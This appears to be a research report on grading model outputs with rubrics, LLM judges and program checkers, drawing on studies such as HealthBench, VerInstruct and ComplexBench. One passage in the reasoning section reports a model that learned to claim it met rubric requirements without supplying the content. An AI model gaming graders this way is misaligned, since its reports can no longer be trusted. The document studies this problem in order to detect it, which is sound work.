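### Adequacy of reasoning

To check reasoning, a program would have to identify each claim, work out which claims are meant to support which others, and decide whether the support is good enough. Programs can do this for mathematical proofs written in a formal language, where every step must follow fixed rules. But advice to a parent relies on medical knowledge that the response mostly leaves unstated, and its steps make the conclusion reasonable without proving it.

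A program can count reasons, but the count doesn't show whether they support the answer. Suppose a checker requires at least three reasons and counts them by the word "because". This response passes: "Give 210 mg because your child has a fever, because paracetamol lowers fevers and because many parents use it." All three reasons are true, but they would support a dose of 100 mg or 400 mg equally well. The response "She weighs 14 kg and the dose is 15 mg per kilogram, so give 210 mg" fails, although it gives the reason that matters. A program could confirm that 14 × 15 = 210, but it would also confirm that 14 × 30 = 420, which is correct arithmetic with the wrong dose per kilogram.

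A correct conclusion doesn't show that the reasoning was adequate either. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) report that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions with expert rubrics.

Language models can assess whether reasons support a conclusion, but surface features can sway them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained with rubric rewards on science tasks that learned to claim its responses met the requirements without supplying the content. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for such language. When the same judge regraded those responses with an instruction not to credit claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A criterion about reasoning should therefore require the judge to look for the steps themselves.

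### How often experts agree

Developers can test a word-limit checker against the true word count, but they can test a judge of clinical appropriateness only against expert opinion, so the judge's accuracy is hard to define where experts disagree. Much of the evidence on this comes from HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Its criteria fall into five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges responses one criterion at a time.

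To test this judge, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 34 of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Each case was one response paired with one criterion, nearly always graded by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two graders who gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would disagree on only about 35% of cases. On these figures, Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

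Comparisons with judges often use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a verdict combines the share of the grader's uses of it that match the reference and the share of the reference's uses that the grader finds. A grader that called every criterion met would therefore have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44, even though it would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts.

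GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and OpenAI concluded that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-generated search summaries, repeated the comparison on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples and got nearly the same result.

Newer studies have made similar comparisons on other data. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians graded the same responses to Chinese medical cases against 30 criteria per case. Each group gave 82,500 verdicts. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians check each Japanese case, and Akyürek and colleagues had experts grade responses in law and finance. The table gives macro-F1, which Hisada and colleagues call balanced F1.

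| Source | Field | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | HealthBench | 0.681 | 0.707 (GPT-4.1) |
| Hisada and colleagues | Medicine, Japan | 0.756 | 0.851 (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Medicine, China | 0.772 | 0.759 (GPT-5.1) |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | 0.813 | 0.802 (GPT-4.1) |

The Japanese result suggests that the judge is probably about as good as a single physician, even though its agreement figure is higher than the physicians'. The physicians' figure measures how often two individuals agreed with each other, whereas the judge's measures how often it agreed with verdicts that a group had settled after discussing disagreements. If each physician independently matched the settled verdict 86% of the time, two of them would agree on about 76% of criteria, as they did.

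Strictness can also differ even when agreement is similar. In the Chinese study, GPT-5.1 accepted 36.9% of criteria, while the two groups of physicians accepted 51.0% and 54.3%. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, judges agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as with one another, but the physicians' scores were about 7 points higher. A constant difference like this matters little for ranking models, but it matters a lot if someone reads a score of 0.6 as meaning that a model does 60% of what physicians would want.

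An average over many criteria can also hide the ones on which the judge does badly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion, since a judge that agrees with clinicians about completeness may not agree with them about whether treatment is appropriate. This is sound advice, but it takes a lot of work for rubrics in which most criteria apply to a single case.

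Some developers instead measure how well several judges agree with one another, which is cheaper. In *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, judges reached a kappa of 0.76, and the paper concludes that the criteria are clear enough for reliable automated scoring. This agreement is good evidence that the judges read the criteria in the same way, but weaker evidence that they read them correctly, because models with similar training may share mistakes.

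### What disagreement can mean

When two experts disagree, the criterion may be vague, the case may lack information, or the experts may hold different professional opinions. The judge's verdict means something different in each situation.

The verdict on a vague criterion depends on how the judge reads it. One physician may take "is clear to a parent" to mean short, and another to mean free of medical terms. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement was lowest on responses that were broadly plausible but left matters such as emergency thresholds, medication limits or follow-up plans implicit. If a criterion doesn't specify whether implicit advice counts, each grader has to decide. Rewording the criterion can fix this, but until then a low score may reflect the rubric's wording more than the quality of the response.

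If the prompt leaves out information, the verdict depends on what the grader assumes. When it doesn't say how many doses the child has had, one physician may assume none and accept "give 210 mg now", while another may reject it as unsafe. The framework by Rao and Callison-Burch allows a judge to answer that it cannot assess a criterion, which is more honest than guessing. The rubric's author can also add the missing fact to the prompt or, if the gap is realistic, reward the response for asking about it.

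If the experts have the same facts, read the criterion the same way and still disagree, the judge has no correct answer to find, and its verdict is one more opinion. The paracetamol dose is a mild example, since a doctor who follows the NHS's age bands might mark 210 mg as too high. In such cases, a developer would learn more from the share of experts who accept the response. Measuring that share takes more than the two graders most HealthBench cases have, since two people who disagree leave no majority.

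Borgohain and Mariathas have some evidence on which explanation is most common. A separate group of physicians had labelled part of the HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was an open medical question, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

This result is surprising, since open medical questions seem likely to divide physicians. Perhaps the criteria for these conversations cover whether the response states the uncertainty, which physicians can agree on without agreeing on the treatment. Whatever the reason, the finding suggests that adding missing information to a benchmark's conversations would reduce disagreement more than avoiding controversial medicine would.

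However, the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between lenient and strict physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The share of evaluative language in a criterion also explains little about disagreement, though this result may not apply to ordinary rubrics because the analysis covered only 34 criteria. Most of the variation was specific to the individual case. Some of it may be inconsistency, but no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't be used to measure how much. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

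Judges are inconsistent too. When Hisada and colleagues had their judge grade the same responses twice on identically worded criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

### Settled and contested criteria

Some criteria need a judge but still have a settled answer. One example is "tells the parent when to seek emergency care". "Take her to hospital if you struggle to wake her" meets it, and "A fever is rarely an emergency" does not. A program would struggle to check this, as with the stiff neck criterion, but a careful reader can do it without medical training. A judge that gets it wrong has made an error, not expressed a different opinion. "Is clinically appropriate", by contrast, is contested in many cases, because competent physicians can read the same response with equal care and reach different verdicts.

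Two finance papers show a similar split. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders disagreed about whether a financial model was reliable and easy to verify and maintain, but rarely about whether numbers were correct. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) found that a judge matched the consensus of three experts on 91.2% of nearly mechanical aspects of a financial model, but on only 82.9% of those about valuation.

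A rubric author can often make a criterion less open to dispute by writing the expected content into it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. Its criterion is "The response mentions limewater turning milky", which anyone can verify by reading, whereas "Describes a suitable test" would require a grader who knows chemistry. A program still can't check the limewater criterion reliably, because a response might say that the solution goes cloudy. Mehta and colleagues recommend the same practice for factual criteria, so that the judge compares the response with a given answer instead of relying on memory.

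The three general fever criteria could become more specific in the same way. The last column gives wording that meets the new criterion but that a search for the obvious phrase would miss.

| General criterion | Criterion with the expected content | Correct wording that a search would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is clinically appropriate | Tells the parent to give no more than four doses in 24 hours | "Once she has had 840 mg in a day, stop" (search: "four doses") |
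| Is clear to a parent | Says how many millilitres to give and of which strength | "Using the 120 mg per 5 ml liquid, fill a 5 ml syringe once, then again to 3.75" (search: "8.75 ml") |
| Gives adequate reasoning | Derives the dose from the child's weight | "At 14 kilos she needs 14 lots of 15 mg" (search: "15 mg per kilogram") |

Agreement can be high on criteria like these. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, each criterion states knowledge that the report must contain, and a clear paraphrase counts. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.841 over 3,695 verdicts, far higher than physicians reached in the medical studies. *RubricsTree* (2026) graded health assistants' answers in two ways. Agreement with physicians was 0.431 using a set of general principles and 0.787 using its own structured rubrics.

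Neither result isolates the effect of the wording, because *DRBench Pro* also differs from the medical benchmarks in subject and task, and *RubricsTree* tested its own product. Instructions to write better criteria do not guarantee that graders will agree. Akyürek and colleagues required criteria to be objective and to contain all the information needed for grading, and independent experts endorsed 93.9% of them as valid. But two experts who applied the criteria to responses reached a kappa of only 0.589.

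Adding the expected content to a criterion also moves some of the disagreement from the grader to the rubric's author. If physicians disagree about whether to give 180 mg or 210 mg, a criterion that names 210 mg makes grading consistent, but only because its author chose a side. Such choices can change how outputs are ranked. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote their own rubrics for the same cases, and each rubric was used to rank the same ten outputs. The typical rank correlation between two clinicians' rubrics ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. If there are no ties, the two rubrics put about 70% to 80% of pairs of outputs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

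In an extreme case from HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found a rubric that awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 points for the same action, because several physicians had contributed criteria and nobody had reconciled them. Even if a judge applied both criteria perfectly, the score would be meaningless.

Specific criteria also cover only what their author thought of. Under the limewater criterion, a response that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets full marks, and one that usefully explains that the test is specific to carbon dioxide gets no extra credit. In the fever rubric, a response could state the four-dose limit and still give dangerous advice about something else. Authors who add specific criteria should therefore also keep "is clinically appropriate", perhaps with a lower weight, and report its score separately because experts are more likely to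 dispute it.

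## Counts from real rubrics: what share a program can verify

In published counts, a program can check about a fifth of criteria: 22.3% in VerInstruct, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, and 17% in a sample from ComplexBench, a benchmark of complicated instructions. Neither dataset is a random sample of the rubrics that developers use, and both figures depend on how the criteria were produced and how "checkable" was defined. The counts suggest that judgement criteria outnumber checkable ones in mixed rubrics, but they don't give a reliable ratio.

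### Two counts

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, built VerInstruct from 25,000 requests and responses in four public collections. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write constraints that each response already met, such as a formal tone or a numbered list, an approach that produces few unrealistic requests. Models handle length limits badly, so a script wrote those from the length of each response. After the team dropped requests with fewer than two constraints, about 22,000 remained, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

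The constraints fall into five types: length, keyword, format, content and style. Peng and colleagues count length and keyword constraints as hard (22.3% of the total) and the other three types as soft (77.7%). An average request therefore has about 1.4 hard constraints and 4.8 soft ones.

In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) describe ComplexBench, which has 1,150 human-written instructions and 5,306 human-written criteria, each a yes-or-no question. To compare their grader with human verdicts, they drew 200 instructions at random and found that rules could verify 17% of the questions. At the benchmark's average of 4.6 questions per instruction, the sample has about 920 questions, so the figure for the whole benchmark could easily be two or three percentage points higher or lower.

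### How the construction of a dataset affects the share

The constraints behind the VerInstruct figure describe features that a response happened to have, so the figure doesn't measure what users ask for. The number of soft constraints also depends on the prompt that produced them. Under that prompt, Llama had to write one constraint of each of ten kinds, including writing style, core meaning, response language, number of paragraphs and list markers, unless the response gave no basis for it. If a shorter prompt had produced half as many soft constraints, the hard share would have been 36% instead of 22%, even though programs could have checked exactly the same constraints.

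ComplexBench starts closer to real use, with instructions that its annotators adapted from real applications and earlier benchmarks. But to make the benchmark cover every constraint type, each annotator's task required a minimum number of constraints of particular types, so the mix partly reflects those quotas. One of the earlier benchmarks was IFEval, which contains only checkable instructions, and this tends to raise the share of constraints a program can verify. The high proportion of constraints on helpfulness and factual accuracy, which matter for almost any request and need a judge, tends to lower it.

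WildChecklists, the dataset from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, uses 130,000 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, but its criteria were generated by a model. Qwen2.5-72B looked at responses of varying quality and listed the ways a response could fail. Viswanathan and colleagues then added the same criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request without off-topic material and to suit the context. They added it because models in early experiments sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Every checklist therefore contains at least one criterion that needs judgement.

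At the other extreme, the checkable share of IFEval is 100% by design. Wen and colleagues say that CELLO, a benchmark of 523 instructions, also includes only constraints that rules can verify. A benchmark that uses a judge for every verdict, such as HealthBench, still has a checkable share above zero, because a program could settle any criterion that only asks for, say, a particular phone number.

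### How the definition affects the share

A program could probably verify more than 22.3% of the constraints in VerInstruct. That figure comes from the paper's appendix, which counts all format constraints as soft because some of them, such as a hierarchical structure, are difficult to check in Python. IFEval-style programs can check many others, including the paragraph counts, required opening or closing sentences and JSON output listed in the prompt for the soft constraints. The paper's method section lists format, along with length and keywords, as a hard constraint that code can verify.

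Peng and colleagues used a third definition when they trained a smaller judge. They took complicated instructions from two other collections, one of them the same set of real chatbot conversations that WildChecklists draws on, and had a model extract and sort the constraints. The model's prompt classed paragraph counts as something simple rules can decide, but response language as something that needs an understanding of meaning, although IFEval checks language by program. This sorting could have given a share closer to that of real requests, but the paper doesn't report the split.

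In ComplexBench, "verifiable by rules" covers some criteria that a program can't decide alone. A language model first finds the part of the response that the question concerns, and the rule then checks that part. For example, if a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words followed by a list of sources, the model has to extract the summary before a program can count its words. This is a sensible way to grade, but it isn't deterministic, since the model may extract the wrong passage. A program can decide at most 17% of the criteria in the sample without a model's help.

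WildChecklists has the strictest rule of the three datasets. The model may write code only for exact checks and must otherwise defer to a human expert. In one example from the prompt, the criterion is whether a school curriculum includes two mid-term exams and a final. The model should defer, because a curriculum can describe the exams in many ways. In another, the criterion is whether a text contains any Arabic, and the model should write a function that looks for characters in the Arabic ranges of Unicode.

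The same prompt calls deferring "95% of the time" the safest choice. This figure is an instruction to the model, which may not have followed it, so it isn't evidence that 5% of the criteria are checkable. The paper doesn't report how many criteria received a program.

Labels for other properties don't show which criteria a program can check. Mehta and colleagues had experts label each criterion in ComplexConstraints as objective or subjective, but the objective criteria include many that a program can't check, such as "Names stiff neck as a warning sign". HealthBench groups its 48,562 criteria by subject, such as accuracy or communication quality. An accuracy criterion might require an exact dose, which a program can look for, or a sound diagnosis, which it can't assess.

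### An upper bound from category totals

Category totals can still limit the share a program can verify if the checkable criteria all fall into a few categories. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from a partly overlapping team, presents RuVerBench, a test of how reliably judges apply rubrics. It contains 1,615 criteria for long research reports and 843 for the work of coding agents (models that edit software by calling tools). All the criteria come from published benchmarks with human-written rubrics.

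The team gave each criterion one category according to the ability needed to verify it. For research reports, the shares are:

| Category | What the criteria cover | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Structure, presentation and required placement | 26.8% |
| Numbers | Counts, dates, time windows and numeric limits | 20.8% |
| Logic | Reasoning, causes and implicit conditions | 22.4% |
| Facts | Claims, evidence and coverage of content | 30.0% |

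If programs could check every criterion on format and numbers but none of the others, the checkable share would be 26.8% + 20.8% = 47.6%. This is a derived upper bound, not a count, and it may be slightly too low because programs may be able to check some criteria on logic or facts. For example, if a tenth of the criteria on facts required only an exact name, the bound would rise by 3 points.

The real share is probably well below 47.6%, because many criteria in the two categories that sound countable can't be checked without understanding the text. One format criterion requires a table's entry for a particular study to include the study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. A program could find the table, but it would struggle to recognize that content if it were worded differently. One criterion on numbers requires all the information in a report to be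 from 2019 to 2023. A program can extract every year from the text, but it can't reliably tell whether "2017" is the date of the evidence or only part of an article's title.

The selection of criteria may also have raised the bound. The team removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, including some that required a subjective preference. If all the removed criteria needed a judge and the rest of the selection did not change the mix, the bound for the original pool would be about 45%.

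ResearchRubrics, one of the sources for these criteria, has its own categories, such as explicit criteria, implicit criteria, references and communication quality. These are no better for separating criteria a program can check from those that need judgement. A criterion on references, for example, could concern whether a source exists or whether it supports a claim.

No similar bound is possible for the coding criteria. Of these, 40.0% concern rules, 38.4% the requested task, 10.9% the use of tools and 10.7% planning, and the two largest categories probably both contain checkable criteria. One task criterion requires the agent to read a file before editing it, which a program could check because the log records every tool call in order. One criterion on rules requires the agent to write to the user in Chinese, which a program can also check. Another requires it to merge repetitive software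 tests into a single test with varying inputs, and deciding which tests are similar enough takes judgement. Coding rubrics may well have a higher checkable share than rubrics for prose, since the log is structured data, but these totals aren't enough to establish that.

The table collects the figures.

| Source | Domain | Author of the criteria | What counts as checkable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
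| Peng and colleagues, VerInstruct | General requests | Llama 3.1 70B, with a script for length | Length and keyword constraints | 22.3%, a count |
| Wen and colleagues, ComplexBench | General and professional requests | People | A rule decides, after a model has found the passage | 17%, a count in a sample of 200 instructions |
| Peng and colleagues, RuVerBench | Research reports | People | All criteria on format and numbers | At most 47.6%, a derived bound |
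| Peng and colleagues, RuVerBench | Coding agents | People | No category fits | No bound possible |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, WildChecklists | Real chatbot requests | Qwen2.5-72B | A simple program decides exactly | Not reported |
| IFEval | Writing requests | Researchers | Every instruction | 100%, by design |

None of these figures comes from a representative audit, so they can't show what share of the criteria in developers' everyday rubrics a program can check. Averaging them would also be wrong, because they measure different things.

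### Count, weight and explained differences

Even an accurate count of criteria doesn't show how much of a score comes from programs, because criteria carry different weights. In the fever rubric, the five criteria that programs might be able to check make up 62.5% of the criteria but only 30% of the weight. On the stricter reading, only three qualify, and they make up 37.5% of the criteria and 20% of the weight.

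Weighting doesn't always reduce the checkable share. One request in WildChecklists asks for a sentence with the word "dense". Its checklist gives a weight of 100 to the presence of the word and 75 to whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical. The first criterion, which a program can check, is half of the list but has 57% of the weight. Every checklist also receives an extra criterion with a weight of 100, and including it lowers the checkable share to a third of the list and 36% of the weight.

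The share by weight also depends on the scale. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics with language models, gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria 1.0 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric has five minor checkable criteria and five critical judgement criteria. The checkable share is 50% by count, 23% with weights of 0.3 and 1.0, and 17% with weights of 1 and 5. Changing the scale can therefore change the share by several percentage points even if the criteria and their importance labels stay the same.

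The way a grader combines verdicts can matter more than all of this. In training on VerInstruct, the reward is the average of two verdicts, one on whether the response meets all the hard constraints and one on whether it meets all the soft ones. Hard constraints are a minority of the dataset but determine half of the reward. In ComplexBench every question counts equally, so the share by weight equals the share by count.

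A third measure is how much of the difference between responses comes from checkable criteria. A criterion that every response meets raises every score but doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones. For example, both sample responses to the request for a sentence with "dense" contained the word, and the program gave each of them 100. The difference in their scores, 97.3 against 96.6, came entirely from the judge, even though the checkable criterion had more weight than the other one.

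For two responses, the calculation is subtraction. The two fever responses compared earlier scored 6 and 17 points. The second earned 3 fewer points than the first on checkable criteria and 14 more on judgement criteria, for a net lead of 11. The checkable criteria account for −3 of those 11 points, or −27%. The share is negative because these criteria favoured the response with the lower total.

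The same idea works for two groups of responses. Tkachenko and colleagues calculate what they call the strong–weak edge of a criterion, which is its pass rate among responses from a stronger model minus its pass rate among responses from a weaker one. They use five strong and three weak responses per task and have a judge assess each response three times on each criterion. Multiplying each edge by the criterion's weight, adding up the products and dividing by the total weight gives the difference between the two models' average scores. The part due to checkable criteria is therefore:

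checkable share of the gap = (sum of weight × edge over checkable criteria) / (sum of weight × edge over all criteria)

With many responses and no obvious division into strong and weak, an auditor can use the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Suppose that four responses to the fever question receive these points:

| Response | Checkable points, of 6 | Judgement points, of 14 | Total |
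|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 9 |

All four give the right dose and meet the word limit, but C and D don't cite a source that exists. The checkable share of the variance is:

share = covariance(checkable points, total) / variance(total)

To calculate the checkable criteria's share of the variance, the auditor subtracts the average number of checkable points (5.5) from each response's checkable points, and the average total (14.5) from its total, then multiplies the two differences. The products for the four responses add up to 5. The squared differences from the average total add up to 61, so the checkable criteria explain 5/61, or about 8%, of the variance. The same calculation for the judgement points gives 56/61, or about 92%.

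In this example, the same five criteria make up 62.5% of the rubric by count, 30% by weight and 8% by explained variance. The last figure depends on the four responses as much as on the rubric. It would have been 100% if the responses had earned equal judgement points and differed only in whether they cited a source. A share of explained variance is therefore meaningful only with a description of the models that wrote the responses.

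The checkable share may also change as models improve. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that models generally did better on constraints about meaning and usefulness than on those about format and wording, so checkable criteria may have separated models fairly well at the time. Leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, so simple format checks separate them less. Rubric writers may respond by dropping such criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues advise against including basic criteria that any existing model would pass. Following this advice would lower the checkable share of new rubrics even if users asked for word limits as often as before.

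The count of checkable criteria shows how many checkers a developer has to write and maintain. Their weight shows how much of the maximum score doesn't depend on a judge. The explained share shows how much they affect the ranking of responses, which matters most for training because a model learns from the differences between its own responses.

### How to audit a set of rubrics

A developer who wants the share for their own rubrics can measure it, and a public audit of rubrics from several fields could use the same procedure. It starts with a written definition of "checkable". Since the published figures differ mainly in how much help the program gets, the definition should record what each check needs instead of forcing a yes or no:

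| Code | What the check needs | Fever example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A program and the response | At most 150 words |
| B | A program and a stored answer | A dose of 210 mg on a line that starts with "Dose:" |
| C | A program and an outside source | Cites a source that exists |
| D | A model to find the passage, then a program | Warning signs in a bulleted list |
| E | A judge | Is clinically appropriate |

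The stiff neck criterion and the three general ones get code E. The fever rubric's checkable share by count is then 12.5% if only code A counts as checkable, 37.5% for codes A through C, and 50% for codes A through D. By weight, the shares are 5%, 20% and 25%. Readers can choose a definition, and the auditor can compare the result with other datasets. The length and keyword constraints in VerInstruct correspond roughly to code A, and ComplexBench's definition to codes A through D.

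The definition also needs a rule for criteria that combine several requirements, such as "gives the dose in milligrams and explains it clearly". The simplest rule is to code them by their most demanding part. Removing them, as RuVerBench did, makes sense for a test of judges but would distort an audit, because the remaining criteria would no longer represent the rubrics in use. The same applies to vague criteria, so an auditor should keep them and assign code E.

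The audit should next sample whole rubrics rather than individual criteria, since the weights only mean something within a rubric. Wen and colleagues show one way to find realistic material. They took 300 instructions from individual users and 300 from business users of a chat service with more than a million daily users, then counted by hand how the instructions combined constraints. Business users wrote more instructions with conditions and nested steps, which suggests that an audit should report results for different groups of users separately. A similar sample of requests, with the rubrics developers wrote for them, would be better evidence on ordinary use than any of the published counts.

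For a share near 20%, a sample of 1,000 independent criteria would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Criteria in the same rubric tend to be alike, which would increase the margin to about 3.4 points with ten criteria per rubric and a correlation of 0.1 between them. Small subgroups need more caution. When RuVerBench took a fifth of its criteria for extra experiments and tried to preserve the mix, the share of coding criteria about tool use still rose from 10.9% to 13.6%.

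Two people should then code every criterion independently. They need the prompt, the whole rubric and any reference material the grader would have. RuVerBench is a good model for this step, although its annotators judged whether responses met the criteria, not whether the criteria were checkable. The team tested several groups of annotators on a pilot set, discussed errors with the best groups and clarified the instructions. Two groups then labelled everything separately, and the team rechecked each disagreement before choosing the final label. The groups agreed on 90.4% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.808.

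That work took about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per criterion, largely because the reports and logs were long. Coding criteria for checkability should take much less time, since the coders don't have to read any responses.

The auditor should report kappa as well as the percentage of agreement, because coders often agree by chance when one answer dominates. If both coders call 20% of criteria checkable and agree on 90% of all criteria, kappa is 0.69. If both call only 5% checkable, they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so 90% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. The share called checkable might still look stable then, but the coders would be choosing different criteria. With five codes, the auditor can calculate kappa for all the codes together and for each possible dividing line, such as A to C against D and E.

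A code is only a prediction that a checker will work. To test it, a programmer should write checkers for a random sample of the criteria coded A to D and run them on responses that people have already labelled, including correct responses with unusual wording and wrong responses that contain the expected words. Peng and colleagues inspected the programs for VerInstruct by hand and found almost no errors, but inspection can miss a program that correctly implements a rule that doesn't match what the criterion means, as a search for "stiff neck" does.

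The auditor should set the acceptable rates of false passes and false fails before the test. Suppose the coders call 200 of 1,000 criteria checkable, and the programmer writes working checkers for 80% of the ones they try. The estimated share falls from 20% to 16%. The programmer should also try some criteria with code E, in case the coders were too cautious. If 5% of the other 800 turn out to be checkable, that adds 40 criteria and brings the estimate back to 20%. The estimate now refers to criteria for which a checker has passed a test.

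The results should include the share by count and by weight for each definition, and the explained share for a named set of models. The auditor also has to say how they averaged over rubrics. If one rubric has 2 criteria and another has 18, and each has one checkable criterion, pooling the criteria gives 2 out of 20, or 10%. Averaging the two rubrics' shares (50% and 5.6%) gives 28%. The pooled figure is better for estimating how many checkers to write. If every prompt counts equally in the final result, as it does in many benchmarks, the average over rubrics is better, with each rubric's share calculated by weight.

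## How hybrid graders divide the criteria and combine the scores

To build a hybrid grader, a developer labels each criterion as a job for a program or for a judge, writes the checkers, validates them and combines all the verdicts into one score. Four research teams describe enough of these steps that their choices can be compared. Peng and colleagues call their grader VerIF, and Guo and colleagues call theirs IFDecorator. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* presents reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, or RLCF. Weng and colleagues add a judge's overall impression to the rubric and the checkers. All four teams use the score as a training signal for thousands of prompts, so language models do most of what a rubric author would otherwise do by hand.

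### Labelling the criteria

The simplest way to divide the criteria is by a fixed list of types. VerIF sends constraints on length, format and keywords to programs and everything else to a judge. Each constraint has either a Python script or the tag "LLM", which means the judge decides during training whether a response meets it. Peng and colleagues generated most of VerIF's constraints by type, so the type determines which of the two a constraint gets.

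A fixed list is predictable, and a developer can test one good word counter and reuse it for every prompt. But the judge gets every criterion the list leaves out. A list limited to length, format and keywords leaves the judge to decide whether a cited source exists, which it can't look up without a search tool. A fixed list can also assign programs criteria that need judgement. "Names stiff neck as a warning sign" looks like a keyword constraint, but a keyword search produces both false positives and false negatives.

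Guo and colleagues start from existing instructions, whose constraints have no labels yet. A language model first splits each instruction into the task, the constraints and any input material. With a second prompt, the model classifies each constraint as hard if a script or pattern match can measure it, and soft if it needs subjective interpretation. For the soft constraints, the model also writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for the judge.

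These definitions don't cover a criterion like stiff neck, which is neither subjective nor scriptable, so the classifier must put it in one class or the other. The prompt does require the model to describe how it would verify each constraint, so a reviewer who reads "search for the phrase stiff neck" can see the problem without running any code.

RLCF labels the criteria and writes the checking code in one step. It uses the same rule as WildChecklists, so the model writes code only for criteria that code can check exactly. The model is told to defer everything else to a "reliable and cheap" human expert, which gives it less reason to attempt a doubtful check. The expert doesn't exist, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scores those criteria.

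The table applies the three methods to the first five fever criteria. The entries are interpretations of the published rules, since nobody has run the systems on this example.

| Criterion | Fixed list | Classification prompt | Code only if exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 150 words | program | program | program |
| 2. Warning signs in a bulleted list | program | program | judge |
| 3. A single dose of 210 mg | judge | program | judge |
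| 4. Cites a source that exists | judge | program | judge |
| 5. Names stiff neck | program | program | judge |

The methods agree only on the word limit. The strict rule seems safest only if the program is compared with a perfect expert, but the actual alternative is a fallible judge. A catalogue lookup makes some mistakes about whether a source exists, but a judge working from memory would probably make more. A better labelling rule would be to estimate the program's and the judge's error rates on each criterion and choose the grader with the lower one, although this requires some responses with known verdicts.

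### Writing the checkers

Weng and colleagues generate their checkers in two stages. First, a language model lists the prompt's explicit constraints that fit one of eleven types. These types cover the number of words, paragraphs or sentences, required or forbidden keywords, the language of the response, its opening or closing text, and rules for lists, output format or punctuation. If nothing fits, the model returns an empty result. Then the model turns each listed constraint into a Python function that only counts or matches text.

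The separation is partly a security measure, because a user's prompt can contain instructions that a model might turn into harmful code. The second stage works from the structured list, so such instructions are less likely to get through. Weng and colleagues still recommend running the checkers in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage.

The first stage also has rules against reading too much into a prompt. For example, a request to explain inflation doesn't count as a requirement to use the word "inflation". Unlike in ComplexBench, a limit on one part of the response doesn't qualify if finding that part requires understanding the text.

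This pipeline derives its checkers only from the prompt, so it would probably produce none for the fever question, because the parent didn't ask for a word limit or a list. The rubric's author added those criteria, and in this system the judge would still grade them. One advantage of this restriction is that the pipeline can't replace "concise" with a word limit the user never set.

Weng and colleagues' first stage found 8,887 constraints in about 5,000 prompts from VerInstruct, or 1.78 per prompt. Peng and colleagues' own count of hard constraints is about 1.4 per prompt. That count leaves out paragraph counts and required openings, which make up 40% of the constraints Weng and colleagues found, so the labelling method noticeably changes how many constraints programs check.

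### Validating the checkers

After generating a checker, Weng and colleagues run it once on a test prompt and response. If the code doesn't compile, crashes or takes too long, a model writes it again, up to three times. The pipeline discards any checker that still fails. This catches broken code but not wrong code. The following checker for a limit of 150 words would pass the test:

```
def check(response):
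    return len(response.split()) >= 150
```

The comparison is reversed, so the checker rejects almost every response that meets the limit and accepts every one that exceeds it. A successful run shows only that the function can return a verdict, and a function that returned "pass" for any text would also run successfully.

To find errors like these, a developer needs test responses with known verdicts. For a word limit, four are enough to expose the most likely mistakes:

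| Test response | Correct verdict | Error that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 words | pass | The comparison points the wrong way |
| 150 words | pass | The code requires fewer than 150 words |
| 151 words | fail | The code accepts everything or is off by one |
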